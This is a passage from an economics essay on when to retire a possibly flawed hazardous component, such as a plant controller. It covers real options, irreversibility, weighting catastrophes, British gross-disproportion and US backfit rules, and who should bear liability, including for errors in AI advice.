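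The size of the margin depends on how much the benefits fluctuate. Suppose they change at random with a yearly variance of *σ*² and an average growth rate of *α*, and the discount rate is *ρ*. In McDonald and Siegel's solution, the company should invest when the benefits reach *ε*/(*ε* − 1) times the cost, where *ε* is the positive root of

½*σ*²*ε*(*ε* − 1) + *αε* = *ρ*

In one of their examples, the benefits have no trend and typically move by about 14% a year (*σ*² = 0.02), and the discount rate is 2%. *ε* is therefore 2, so the company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A project that only breaks even today is worth 25 cents per dollar of its cost, because the company may never have to build it. In the published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986) also apply the analysis to scrapping a project, which is closer to retiring a component.

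Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the idea standard in a 1994 book on investment. They treat the lost chance to wait as one of the costs of investing, as the OECD explains in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis. Ben Bernanke had argued earlier, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), that a firm should invest only when delaying the project would cost more than the firm expects to gain from what it would learn by waiting.

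Safety spending doesn't always have to be worth twice its cost to be justified. McDonald and Siegel's investor sees the project's value change from day to day, but an operator's estimate of how likely a rare failure is hardly changes unless somebody investigates, so the operator may gain little by waiting without investigating.

### Irreversible harm

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, applied similar reasoning to irreversible harm. The OECD chapter illustrates it with a forest that its owner could keep or clear for farming. Keeping the forest for one period and then clearing it yields 140 in total, whether or not the forest turns out to be valuable. Keeping it after that yields a total of 320 if it turns out to be valuable, but only 60 if it turns out to be less valuable. An owner who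 waits can find out which case applies and take either 320 or 140, while one who clears the forest now gives up any chance of the 320.

Continuing to run a hazardous component is the choice that may be irreversible. A company that switches off its controller can keep a copy and reinstall it later, but it cannot undo an explosion. The comparison with the forest is imperfect, though, because clearing a forest certainly destroys it, while another year of operation probably does no harm. The case for stopping early therefore depends on how likely harm is during the wait.

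*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) examines decisions in which both the spending and the damage may be irreversible. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now too strongly if it ignores the option to delay irrecoverable spending, and favours waiting too strongly if it ignores permanent damage. In the first model Pindyck solves, more uncertainty about future damage makes it best to wait until the damage is more severe. But pollution in that model builds up gradually, so acting late still prevents most of the later harm, whereas an operator who acts after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it.

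Economists have also found exceptions to Arrow and Fisher's result. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, the prospect of learning more favours keeping options open in more situations than people had recognised. Exceptions can arise when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

The effect may also be small in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. The chapter found too few similar studies to say whether this is typical. It also notes that delaying has no benefit if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty.

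### Three ways to wait a year

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. The company with the 20 controllers can't count on that, so it has to ask what it would learn in a year.

Suppose the company's engineers, after taking the safe record into account, think there is a 10% chance that the controller has a dangerous flaw. If it does, it has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe at a given plant, and otherwise it never causes one. A new controller would be almost perfectly safe. At one plant, the expected loss from keeping the old one is 10% of 1% of $3 billion, or $3 million a year. If the company keeps it indefinitely, the present value of that loss at a 5% discount rate is about $60 million, twice the $30 million cost of replacing the controller.

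Waiting a year adds $3 million of expected loss in every case. It also postpones any replacement, which lowers the present value of the $30 million cost to about $28.6 million.

In the best case, waiting ends with a free test that shows whether the controller is flawed. The company then has only a 10% chance of needing to buy a new one, at an expected cost of $2.9 million, which brings the total expected cost to about $5.9 million. The test is worth up to $24 million a plant compared with replacing the controller now. If the flaw is in the shared design, one test could settle the question for all 20 plants, and the company could afford to spend a great deal on it.

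If the company runs the plant for another year without a catastrophe, the Bayesian updating described earlier lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 9.9%. The company would still want to replace the controller, and the delay would have raised the cost to about $31.6 million. One plant would have to run for about 74 years without a catastrophe to lower the chance of a flaw to 5%, where the expected loss equals the break-even figure of $1.5 million a year. Twenty plants that shared any flaw could provide the same evidence in less than four years if their failures were independent, but they would take 20 times the risk each year.

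A third possible test misses half of all flaws but never raises a false alarm. A controller that passes still has a 5.3% chance of being flawed, which means an expected loss of $1.58 million a year. That is just above the break-even figure, so by the yearly rule the company would replace the controller whether it passed or failed, and waiting for the test would cost $31.6 million.

| Choice at one plant | Expected cost |
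|---|---|
| Keep the controller indefinitely | $60 million |
| Replace it now | $30 million |
| Wait a year, test for every flaw, replace only if flawed | $5.9 million |
| Wait a year without testing, then replace | $31.6 million |
| Wait a year, run the test that misses half of flaws, then replace | $31.6 million |

Delay is therefore worthwhile only to the extent that the planned investigation could change the decision. Before agreeing to wait, a board should ask which results would lead it to keep the controller, which would lead it to replace the controller, and when those results will arrive. A good enough test can justify a long delay. Waiting for the perfect test would still be cheaper than replacing the controller now even if the test took about 12 years, although a plant with a flawed controller would have about an 11% chance of a catastrophe during that time.

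An operator may also wait for a cheaper replacement. The price would have to fall by about $1.7 million, or 5.5%, for a one-year delay without any test to pay. A refiner hoping for a new catalyst that makes conversion cheaper could do the same calculation with its own estimate of the risk during the wait.

### When the bad news is a catastrophe

The yearly rule assumes that the company would keep the controller forever, even after a catastrophe proved it was flawed. A real company would presumably replace it then. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, analyse this kind of decision as a stopping problem, which means choosing when to give up an activity while still learning about it. Their example is the lithium-ion battery, which is lighter than the older nickel-cadmium type. After people suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus returned to nickel-cadmium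 for its A350.

In the model, users choose between a risky machine with an unknown failure rate and a safe machine with a known cost. In the simplest version, a good risky machine never breaks down, so one breakdown proves that the machine is bad and everyone switches permanently to the safe one. Each day without a breakdown makes users slightly more confident that the risky machine is good, so if it was worth using at the start, they have no reason to stop before the first breakdown.

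For one plant, the best policy is to keep the controller if the chance of a flaw is below

*K*(*r* + *h*) / [*h*(*L* + *K*)]

where *K* is the replacement cost, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, *r* is the discount rate and *h* is a flawed controller's yearly failure probability. With the example's numbers this is 5.9%, a little above the 5% from the yearly rule. At a 10% chance of a flaw, keeping the controller until it fails costs about $50 million instead of $60 million, because the company suffers at most one catastrophe. Replacing it now for $30 million is still better.

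The difference matters for the test that misses half of all flaws. A controller that passes has a 5.3% chance of a flaw, which falls between the two thresholds. Keeping it until it fails would cost $26.6 million, less than the $30 million for replacing it, so the test can change the decision. With this policy, waiting a year for the test would cost about $28 million. But if the test misses 60% of flaws, a controller that passes has a 6.25% chance of a flaw, and the company would replace it under either rule.

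The result is more troubling for the 20 plants together, because the company would save money by using one plant, and the people around it, as a warning system for the others. If all the plants share the flaw but fail independently, the first catastrophe would alert the company to the danger at the other 19, and the threshold rises to 20.8%. Running every plant until the first catastrophe would cost $288 million on average, compared with $600 million for replacing all the controllers now.

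This calculation assumes that the company can replace the other controllers before a second plant fails. It also assumes that the plants would fail one at a time, although copies with a shared flaw might all fail in the same heatwave. Even if both assumptions hold, the conclusion reverses when a catastrophe costs more than $6.9 billion.

As the loss from a catastrophe grows, the acceptable chance of a flaw falls towards zero. If a catastrophe cost $30 billion, the highest acceptable chance would be about 0.6% for one plant and 2.5% for 20. If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, the operator can't plan to learn from the first one. It has to find any flaw some other way, or stop using the component while there is still a real chance that it has one.

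Near misses are one source of such information. Keller and Rady also consider machines that sometimes break down even when they are good, so a single breakdown makes users suspect a bad machine but doesn't prove it is one. A near miss gives similar evidence without the catastrophe. Suppose a flawed controller would have a near miss in one year out of ten at each plant, a sound one would have none, and the company has never recorded them. If it starts recording them and sees none at its 20 plants for a year, the chance of a shared flaw falls from 10% to about 1.3%, low enough to keep the controller. If it recorded only catastrophes, the same year would lower the chance to just 8.3%. The broken bearings on the MD-11 were a warning of this kind.

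Separate firms can also learn from each other's breakdowns. Keller and Rady find that firms that can see each other's results keep using a risky machine at a somewhat higher chance of a flaw than a lone firm would accept, because each expects to benefit if the others' experience is reassuring. They still stop sooner than they would if they shared all the costs, because each firm bears the cost of its own breakdowns while everyone learns from them.

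### Making the wait cheaper

An operator can take limited measures while investigating a component, instead of replacing it now or running it unchanged. Pindyck notes that governments can often begin with limited policies while they learn more. He also cites work by Charles Kolstad, who found in a model of greenhouse gases that temporary emission cuts were better than permanent ones.

For the company, a temporary safeguard is worthwhile if it costs less than the losses it prevents during the wait. The automatic shutdown system described earlier costs $2 million a plant. If it halves the failure probability, it saves about $1.5 million in expected losses in the first year and nearly as much in the second. It would lose money if the company scrapped it after a one-year wait, but it would pay for itself over a two-year wait.

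Partial shutdown works in a similar way. In Keller and Rady's model, users can divide their activity between the risky and safe machines. Using the risky machine half as much halves both the chance of a breakdown and the rate at which its users learn from running it. The lost experience matters little if the company is waiting for a laboratory test, which can continue at full speed.

Running a chemical plant at half capacity for a year would probably cost far more than the $1.5 million of expected loss it avoids. If operators can take over, as they can at Yokkaichi, it would make more sense to stop using the controller only when a failure is most likely, such as during start-up or extreme weather.

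FedEx waited in the most cautious way, keeping its MD-11s on the ground while Boeing designed a repair. This was expensive, but the aircraft could not lose an engine in flight during those months. The grounding was compulsory, so it is not evidence that an airline would choose to pay that much.

A temporary safeguard can easily become permanent, because a good one weakens the case for replacing the component. That may be the right outcome if the safeguard works as well as the engineers think. But an operator that intends the safeguard to be temporary should set a date to review it and decide in advance what evidence would justify keeping the component.

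The company can also use the waiting period to prepare for a bad result. The $5.9 million figure is based on the company replacing a flawed controller as soon as the test finds the flaw. If replacement took another two years and the plant kept running, the expected cost would rise by almost $6 million. Early design work and safety approvals that cut the delay to one year would save nearly $3 million a plant on average, even though the company would have a 90% chance of never needing them.

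## Should a possible catastrophe count for more than its expected cost?

The break-even rule treats a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $3 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1.5 million. Many people would rather lose the $1.5 million, and some would pay several times as much to avoid the gamble. If they are right, the company should replace its controllers even if that reduces the risk by less than the rule requires.

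The argument for using expected cost alone is that it prevents the most harm for the money. Suppose the company spends $15 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $1.5 million, because the loss would come as a catastrophe. If other safety measures prevent a dollar of harm for every dollar spent, spending the same money on them could have prevented ten times as much harm. When the harm is deaths, giving catastrophes extra weight means more people die in ordinary accidents.

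Averages are also a good guide for an organisation that takes many independent risks or shares each one among many people. In 1970, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that governments should largely ignore risk when choosing public investments because they can spread it across many taxpayers. If 50 million taxpayers share a $3 billion loss, each pays $60. But people can't divide deaths and injuries this way, and much of the harm from an explosion would fall on those living near the plant.

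### Risk aversion and ruin

A loss usually hurts more when it leaves a person with less. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which losing 1% of one's wealth is equally bad for rich and poor. An owner with wealth *W* would then pay about

*pW* ln(*W* / (*W* − *L*))

to remove a small probability *p* of losing *L*. Dividing this by the expected loss, *pL*, gives the extra weight the owner should put on the loss. For a loss of $3 billion, the weights are:

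| Owner's wealth | Weight on the expected loss |
|---|---|
| $30 billion | 1.05 |
| $10 billion | 1.2 |
| $4 billion | 1.8 |
| $3.1 billion | 3.5 |

Risk aversion therefore adds little unless the owner could lose most of what they have. Shareholders who own pieces of many companies have little reason to count a possible catastrophe for much more than its expected cost, while a town that could lose most of its houses has a much better reason to do so.

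Ruin also prevents a company from recovering its losses later. Suppose a company accepts 20 independent risks, each with a 1-in-200 chance a year of destroying it, because each earns more than its expected cost. The company has a 63% chance of being destroyed within ten years. Each risk looked worth taking because the company counted only the immediate damage and left out the future profits it would lose from the rest of its business. Including those profits in *L* corrects much of the mistake without giving catastrophes extra weight.

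### When the worst cases dominate the average

The $3 billion in the example is an estimate. If engineers think a catastrophe has a 90% chance of costing $1 billion and a 10% chance of costing $21 billion, the average is $3 billion. A company that used only the most likely figure, $1 billion, would get a break-even probability of about 1 in 670 instead of 1 in 2,000. Averaging over the possible losses avoids this error.

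Averaging works less well when the result depends on events that nobody has seen. Suppose every catastrophe costs at least $1 billion, and the chance that it costs more than *x* billion is 1/*x*^*α*. This is a Pareto distribution with an average of *α*/(*α* − 1) billion dollars. If *α* is 1.5, the average is $3 billion and 3% of catastrophes cost more than $10 billion. If *α* is 1.1, the average is $11 billion, but still only 8% cost more than $10 billion. If *α* is 1, the average is infinite. The company would need records of dozens of catastrophes to tell whether *α* is 1.5 or 1.1. Economists call such distributions fat-tailed because the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger.

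Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that fat tails can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer depends on how poor future people might be, because an extra unit is worth more to people who have little.

Weitzman assumed that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that people have only limited data from which to estimate how variable future growth is. If growth followed a bell curve of known width, extreme poverty would be so unlikely that the average value of an extra unit would be finite. Having to estimate the width turns the bell curve into Student's *t*-distribution, which has fatter tails. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of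 an extra unit then grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power law. Their product grows without limit, so the average is infinite, and people should apparently give up almost everything for a little more security. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

If a possible catastrophe has an infinite expected cost, an analyst can make it finite by limiting how bad the outcome could be, for example by assigning a finite value to the survival of civilisation. But the recommended spending then depends heavily on that limit, which is largely a guess.

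William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If the value of consumption rose without limit, a society would pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin, which no society does. In a later paper, he added that the worst outcomes dominate only if people can't learn about the danger and respond in time. He agreed with Weitzman that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal.

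Nordhaus is right about a hazard like the company's plant, because an explosion can destroy only what is within its reach. Even if *α* is 1, capping the loss at $100 billion gives an average loss of $5.6 billion, and raising the cap to $1 trillion increases that only to $7.9 billion. His point about learning is less helpful here, since an explosion leaves no time to respond. Weitzman's argument is stronger for hazards that threaten a whole society, but it gives no way to choose between two options that could both end in disaster.

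### Gross disproportion in British law

British employers must reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard safety professionals usually call ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer can reject a practicable measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore expects employers to adopt some measures that cost more than the harm they prevent.

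The disproportion factor is the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which the employer must still act. With a factor of *F*, and with equal running costs, the break-even probability becomes *rK* / (*FL*). For the company's controller, this gives:

| Disproportion factor | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain expected cost) | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 |

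The courts have never said what ratio counts as gross, and HSE has no formula for it. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, repeats figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* also raises the factor as the risk increases, starting from just above 1.

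A factor of 10 is therefore meant for plants that are already dangerous. If a plant's total failure probability is 1 in 500, its operator might have to pay $30 million to reduce it by 1 in 20,000. If the total is 1 in 20,000, a lower factor would probably apply, and the operator could refuse to pay for the same reduction.

HSE also gives safety extra weight by discounting health benefits at an effective 1.5% a year and costs at 3.5%. If the whole $3 billion were harm to health and the new controller lasted indefinitely, these rates alone would lower the break-even probability to about 1 in 6,700. An analyst who then applied a factor of 10 would lower it to about 1 in 67,000, perhaps without intending to give safety that much weight.

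Under either regulator's guidance, a cost-benefit calculation can't settle the decision by itself, and an operator can't use one to avoid following established good practice. The operator also can't argue that it is unable to afford a measure, although ONR lets it count the profits it loses during installation as a cost. ONR may accept that an improvement is not worth making at an old plant, but usually only if the plant is irrevocably committed to closing within about ten years.

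Some lawyers and economists think the test is too strict. Nail (2025), writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, cites a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court that called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In November 2025, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton proposed replacing the gross disproportion test with a broader test of proportionality. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) says that employers would then also consider whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity. The barristers think such a change could affect every high-hazard industry. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define gross disproportion in law for nuclear employers and said it intended to finalise any changes before the end of the year.

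### The American backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can impose most new safety requirements on existing nuclear plants only if they would substantially increase protection and the increase justifies the cost. Its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, sets this test but exempts changes that a plant needs to comply with existing rules or to give the public adequate protection.

The two countries could treat the company's $2 million shutdown system differently. If the system lowered the failure probability by 1 in 25,000, it would save slightly more than it costs. A British operator would have to install it unless the operator could show that doing so was grossly disproportionate for some other reason, such as great practical difficulty. The NRC might be unable to require it, because so small an improvement may not count as substantial.

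After the Fukushima accident, NRC staff recommended that some older boiling-water reactors install filtered vents, which would trap radioactive material when operators released pressure from a damaged reactor. The cost exceeded the benefits that the staff could express in dollars, but they argued that other benefits justified it. In 2013, the commissioners ordered stronger vents without requiring filters. A disproportion factor above 1 would have allowed the cost to exceed the dollar benefits by some margin, so the staff would have had less need to rely on benefits they could not measure.

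The NRC may soon give up a principle closer to the British one. The Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026) reports that the agency has proposed to stop requiring plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The legal limits on exposure would stay the same, with stricter precautions for workers whose doses approach them. A plant well below the limits would then have less legal reason to reduce exposure further, even when doing so is cheap.

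### Several catastrophes at once

British and American regulators both tend to judge one safety measure at a time. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can give the wrong answer when the measures are very expensive. In their model, each catastrophe would destroy part of a society's consumption, and averting it costs a permanent share *τ* of consumption. The society would be willing to give up a share *w* to avert that catastrophe alone. If its aversion to risk is *η*, which is greater than 1, it should choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

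(1 + sum of *B*) / (product of (1 + *K*))

where *B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − *η*) − 1 and, for this formula only, *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1 − *η*) − 1. Averting nothing scores 1. The benefits add up, but the costs multiply, because each payment leaves the society poorer and makes the next one hurt more.

Suppose there are three such catastrophes and *η* is 2. If averting each one is worth 23% of consumption and costs 20%, each project passes its own cost-benefit test.

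| Catastrophes averted | Most the society would pay | Total cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 20% | 1.04 |
| Two | 37.4% | 36% | 1.02 |
| Three | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.97 |

The society should avert only one of the three catastrophes. Averting all three would leave it worse off than averting none, even though averting any one of them alone would be worthwhile.

The company's $30 million is far too small a share of any country's consumption for this to matter, so the ordinary break-even rule works for a single plant. But a company with ten hazardous components and money to replace only two should compare all ten before replacing any. A regulator that applied a factor of 10 to every hazard could also make an industry spend far more in total than anyone would have approved at the start.

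### When retirement kills

The British test also leaves out some of the harm that retirement can cause. ONR tells inspectors to exclude risks and costs outside the operator's undertaking when they compare a safety measure's cost with its benefit. It can consider some wider risks when deciding whether to enforce the law, but says it has no authority to weigh "keeping the lights on". If coal-fired power stations replaced a closed reactor, the operator's calculation would omit deaths from the smoke. The government plans to let ONR consider climate, national security and economic growth.

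Jarvis and colleagues' study of Germany's nuclear exit suggests how many deaths that could leave out. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from power stations and used it to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. From the difference, they calculated the extra pollution and the deaths it would cause. A 2019 version of the paper put the deaths at about 1,100 a year and the total cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths. The published version gives a lower range for the cost, €3 billion to €8 billion.

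These are estimated deaths, and nobody can name the victims. Air pollution mostly kills people who are already old or ill, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would reduce the cost. The estimates also assume that the closures didn't affect the growth of wind and solar power. If the closures encouraged Germany to build more of either, the estimated harm is too high. Supporters of the exit could also argue that the deaths count against Germany's choice to close reactors before coal plants. These objections could lower the estimate, but they don't show that the closures were harmless.

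The remaining objection is that a nuclear accident should count for more than its expected cost. If an accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, the published estimates imply that the closures were worthwhile only if they prevented more than one accident every 60 to 170 years. Ten reactors had closed by the end of 2017, so that is one accident every 600 to 1,700 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have had two accidents in the worst class, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one every 10,000. The closures therefore look like a clear mistake on expected cost alone.

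If Germany weighted a nuclear accident at ten times its expected cost, the break-even rate would fall to one accident in every 6,000 to 17,000 reactor-years. The historical rate worldwide, about one in 10,000, is within that range, so the closures would become defensible. But this depends on giving no extra weight to deaths from coal. An accident that leaves a region uninhabitable does harm that smoke doesn't, which may justify some difference in weight. It's much harder to justify counting a death from radiation ten times as much as a death from smoke.

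Removing a component can also cause a catastrophe, such as a long power cut in winter, and the same factor has to apply to that. Suppose retiring the company's controller would prevent an expected $300,000 a year in catastrophic losses at each plant, at the usual cost of $1.5 million a year. A factor of 10 raises the benefit to $3 million, so the company should retire it. Now suppose retirement also creates a 1-in-12,000 yearly chance of a supply failure that would cost $3 billion, an expected loss of $250,000. If the company applies the factor only to the explosion, the benefit minus this loss is $2.75 million, which still exceeds the $1.5 million cost. If it applies the factor to both, the difference is only $500,000, and it should keep the controller.

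## Who bears the loss, and who should decide?

The calculations so far include the whole $3 billion loss from a catastrophe, whoever suffers it. An operator may count only the part it would have to pay, which can't be more than it owns.

### When the operator can't pay

Suppose each of the company's 20 plants belongs to a separate subsidiary worth $600 million, and the parent company doesn't have to pay a subsidiary's debts. A catastrophe would bankrupt the subsidiary, but its owners would lose $600 million and other people would bear the remaining $2.4 billion. Replacing the controller costs the equivalent of $1.5 million a year, so the subsidiary's break-even probability is $1.5 million divided by $600 million, or 1 in 400, while society's is still 1 in 2,000.

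Between those two figures, the subsidiary keeps the old controller even though replacing it would benefit society overall. For example, a new controller that lowers the failure probability by 1 in 1,000 would save $3 million a year in expected losses, twice its cost, but the subsidiary's share of that saving would be only $600,000.

Lawyers call a person or firm that can't pay for all the harm it causes "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such firms engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care. He gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. In his model, a firm takes less care the less it owns, and below a certain level of assets it takes none.

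The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. If the old controller's failure probability is 1 in 300 and the new one's is 1 in 1,000, replacement would lower the subsidiary's expected payments under strict liability by $1.4 million a year, slightly less than the replacement costs. Under a negligence rule, if a court would consider it careless to keep the old controller, replacement would free the subsidiary from liability, saving it an expected $2 million a year. Shavell therefore finds that negligence rules give firms with few assets a stronger reason to take care. But a court can apply such a rule only if it knows which controller a careful operator would use, and a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the risk that remains.

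A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reaches the opposite result for precautions that cost money, such as a new controller. Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that money spent on precautions can no longer be lost in a lawsuit, so the precautions effectively cost less than their price. He adds that this matters less when accidents are rare. At a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, having $30 million less to lose is worth only $30,000 a year to the subsidiary, too little to change the result here.

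### Waiting for a competitor

A firm may refuse to replace a component even if it would like the whole industry to do so. Suppose two firms, each with one plant, are the only suppliers of a chemical that their customers must have. Each firm can lease a safer controller for a per-tonne charge that totals $1.5 million a year. The controller would reduce that firm's own expected loss by $600,000 a year.

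If both firms switch, they can pass the whole charge on to their customers and keep the $600,000 safety saving. If only one switches, its rival can undercut it. Suppose the firm that switches then loses $1 million a year in profit to its rival. After the safety saving, it is $400,000 worse off.

| | Firm B keeps | Firm B replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +$1 million, B: −$400,000 |
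| Firm A replaces | A: −$400,000, B: +$1 million | A: +$600,000, B: +$600,000 |

Each firm earns $400,000 a year more by keeping the old controller, whatever its rival does. Both therefore keep it, although both would gain if they replaced it together. Neither firm could rely on the other's promise to switch at the same time, because each would profit from breaking it.

A common deadline solves the problem if missing it costs a firm more than $400,000 a year. Each firm then does better by replacing the controller, and both are $600,000 a year better off than if both had kept it. Firms in this position might welcome the rule, although their customers would pay for it.

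If undercutting brought in only $500,000 a year, the deadline might need hardly any penalty. Each firm would prefer to switch if it was sure its rival would, but would wait if it expected its rival to wait. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe a similar problem among buyers of a technology that becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The buyers' expectations of each other can decide the outcome, and an agreed standard can help them coordinate. A deadline could similarly help assure each firm that the other will switch.

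A deadline works less well if a third firm can supply the same customers from a country where it doesn't apply. Suppose a foreign plant uses the old controller but otherwise has the same production costs. If shipping one plant's output costs less than $1.5 million a year, the foreign firm can undercut both domestic firms after they switch, and both production and the danger would move abroad. If shipping costs more than that, the domestic firms can pass on the whole charge and production stays where it is. The regulator could apply the same requirement to imports, but it would have to find out how foreign plants operate.

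### Too important to close

A regulator may threaten to close a plant if its operator won't replace the controller. Suppose nobody else makes the plant's chemical, and closing the plant would cost its customers $20 million a year. If the old controller's failure probability is 1 in 1,000, keeping the plant open costs society an expected $3 million a year. Closing it would do almost seven times as much harm as it would prevent, so the operator has little reason to believe the threat.

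The operator also has little reason to make others less dependent on it. If it helped a second producer start up, the cost of closing the plant might fall to $2 million a year. The regulator could then credibly threaten to close it, and the operator would have to replace the controller. The replacement would cost the operator $900,000 a year after its own safety saving, even if helping the second producer cost nothing. Customers and regulators who want a second source of supply will probably have to arrange one themselves.

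*Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives a similar example. A private company runs a city's water system under a 30-year contract. If the government signals that it will renew the contract, the company can let service quality fall because it no longer fears losing the business.

A threat of closure can still have some effect. A regulator that deals with many plants might accept the loss from closing one so that the others take the threat seriously. Public anger after a serious near miss could also make closure more likely than one would expect from the figures.

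### Dependence on one supplier

The operator may depend on its own supplier in the same way. A company that wins a contract in open competition comes to control equipment or knowledge specific to that customer, which gives it an advantage over its rivals the next time. According to Farrell and Klemperer, the economist Oliver Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation".

If replacing a controller costs the equivalent of $1.5 million a year, the existing supplier can raise its fees by almost that much before an equally safe rival becomes cheaper. Across 20 plants, that comes to nearly $30 million a year. Suppliers may offer large discounts to win the first sale, so a company that later pays high fees has not necessarily paid too much overall. But Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than to lower them.

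Replacing the old controller would save the company its fees, so higher fees strengthen the case for replacement. However, the new supplier could also raise its prices once the company depends on it. The company should negotiate future fees before installation, while other suppliers are still competing for the contract.

Some suppliers reassure buyers by licensing a competitor to make the same product, and some buyers pay more to use two suppliers. Both arrangements can protect equally well against high prices, but they differ in safety. A licensed copy of the controller would have the same flaws as the original. If the company used a different design at ten of its plants, a flaw in one design would affect only half of the plants. But the company would have to test and maintain two systems, and both designs might still fail in the same difficult conditions.

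### Making the operator pay

One way to deal with limited assets is to hold the parent company strictly liable as well. The 20 subsidiaries are worth $12 billion together, so the parent could pay the full $3 billion, and its break-even probability would fall to 1 in 2,000. Shavell notes that this works to the extent that the parent has money at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. The main weakness is that owners can put their money out of a court's reach or sell the plant to someone with fewer assets.

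The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when society gains more from an innovation than the firm that introduces it does, the risk of lawsuits may discourage the firm too much from introducing it. They suggest that governments set safety standards and reduce or remove liability for firms that meet them. This is a reasonable argument for protecting the supplier of a new controller, but a much weaker one for protecting an operator that has used the old controller for ten years.

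Compulsory insurance is another option. A subsidiary worth $600 million would be unlikely to buy $3 billion of cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that its owners wouldn't otherwise bear. If the law required full cover, a fair premium at an annual failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would be $3 million a year. Switching to a nearly perfect controller would save almost all of that, so the subsidiary would replace its old one.

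This depends on the insurer charging less for the safer controller. If the premium were the same for both, a fully insured subsidiary would gain nothing from replacement. It might keep a controller with a 1-in-100 chance of failing each year that it would have replaced if uninsured. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance can reduce care when insurers can't observe it. An insurer can easily see which controller a plant uses, but it may not know any better than others how likely that controller is to fail. The two engineers who studied the same 200 clean plant-years would set fair premiums of $15 million and $250,000 a year.

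A regulator could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets to operate. This doesn't weaken firms' reason to take care, but it can exclude some whose plants are worth having. In Shavell's analysis, the best minimum is always lower than the harm a firm could cause. A minimum of $3 billion would exclude all 20 subsidiaries, including any whose controllers were perfectly safe.

### Who should pay for an AI system's mistakes?

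When the component is an AI system, a court could hold either its developer or its operator liable. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare these two options in a theoretical model of a professional, such as a doctor, who uses AI advice that is sometimes made up. The professional can put effort into checking the advice. The developer can spend money making the system more accurate, but buyers can't see how much it spends.

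If professionals are liable, they check the advice whenever that is worthwhile for society. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but less than would be ideal. Professionals may then check too little, because the developer will pay for the mistakes.

When professionals check the system's advice well, the developer also gains less from making it accurate. If they catch 80% of the made-up advice, preventing an error saves the developer only a fifth as much in expected damages as it would without checking. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operators should be liable only when their checking is essential. They favour holding the developer liable once the system is accurate enough to use without checking.

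The operator of a plant controller decides when to retire it. This weighs against making the supplier liable, which otherwise seems reasonable because the controller may adjust valves too often for anyone to check each movement. If a supplier sold the controller outright ten years ago and now had to pay for any catastrophe, it could no longer charge the operator for the risk, and the operator would have even less reason to replace the controller.

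De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier, who found that it may be desirable to make manufacturers pay whatever users can't. In the example, the subsidiary would still risk its $600 million, and the supplier would owe the other $2.4 billion. The supplier would then have a strong reason to find flaws and warn its customers, if it had enough money to pay.

### Who knows enough to decide?

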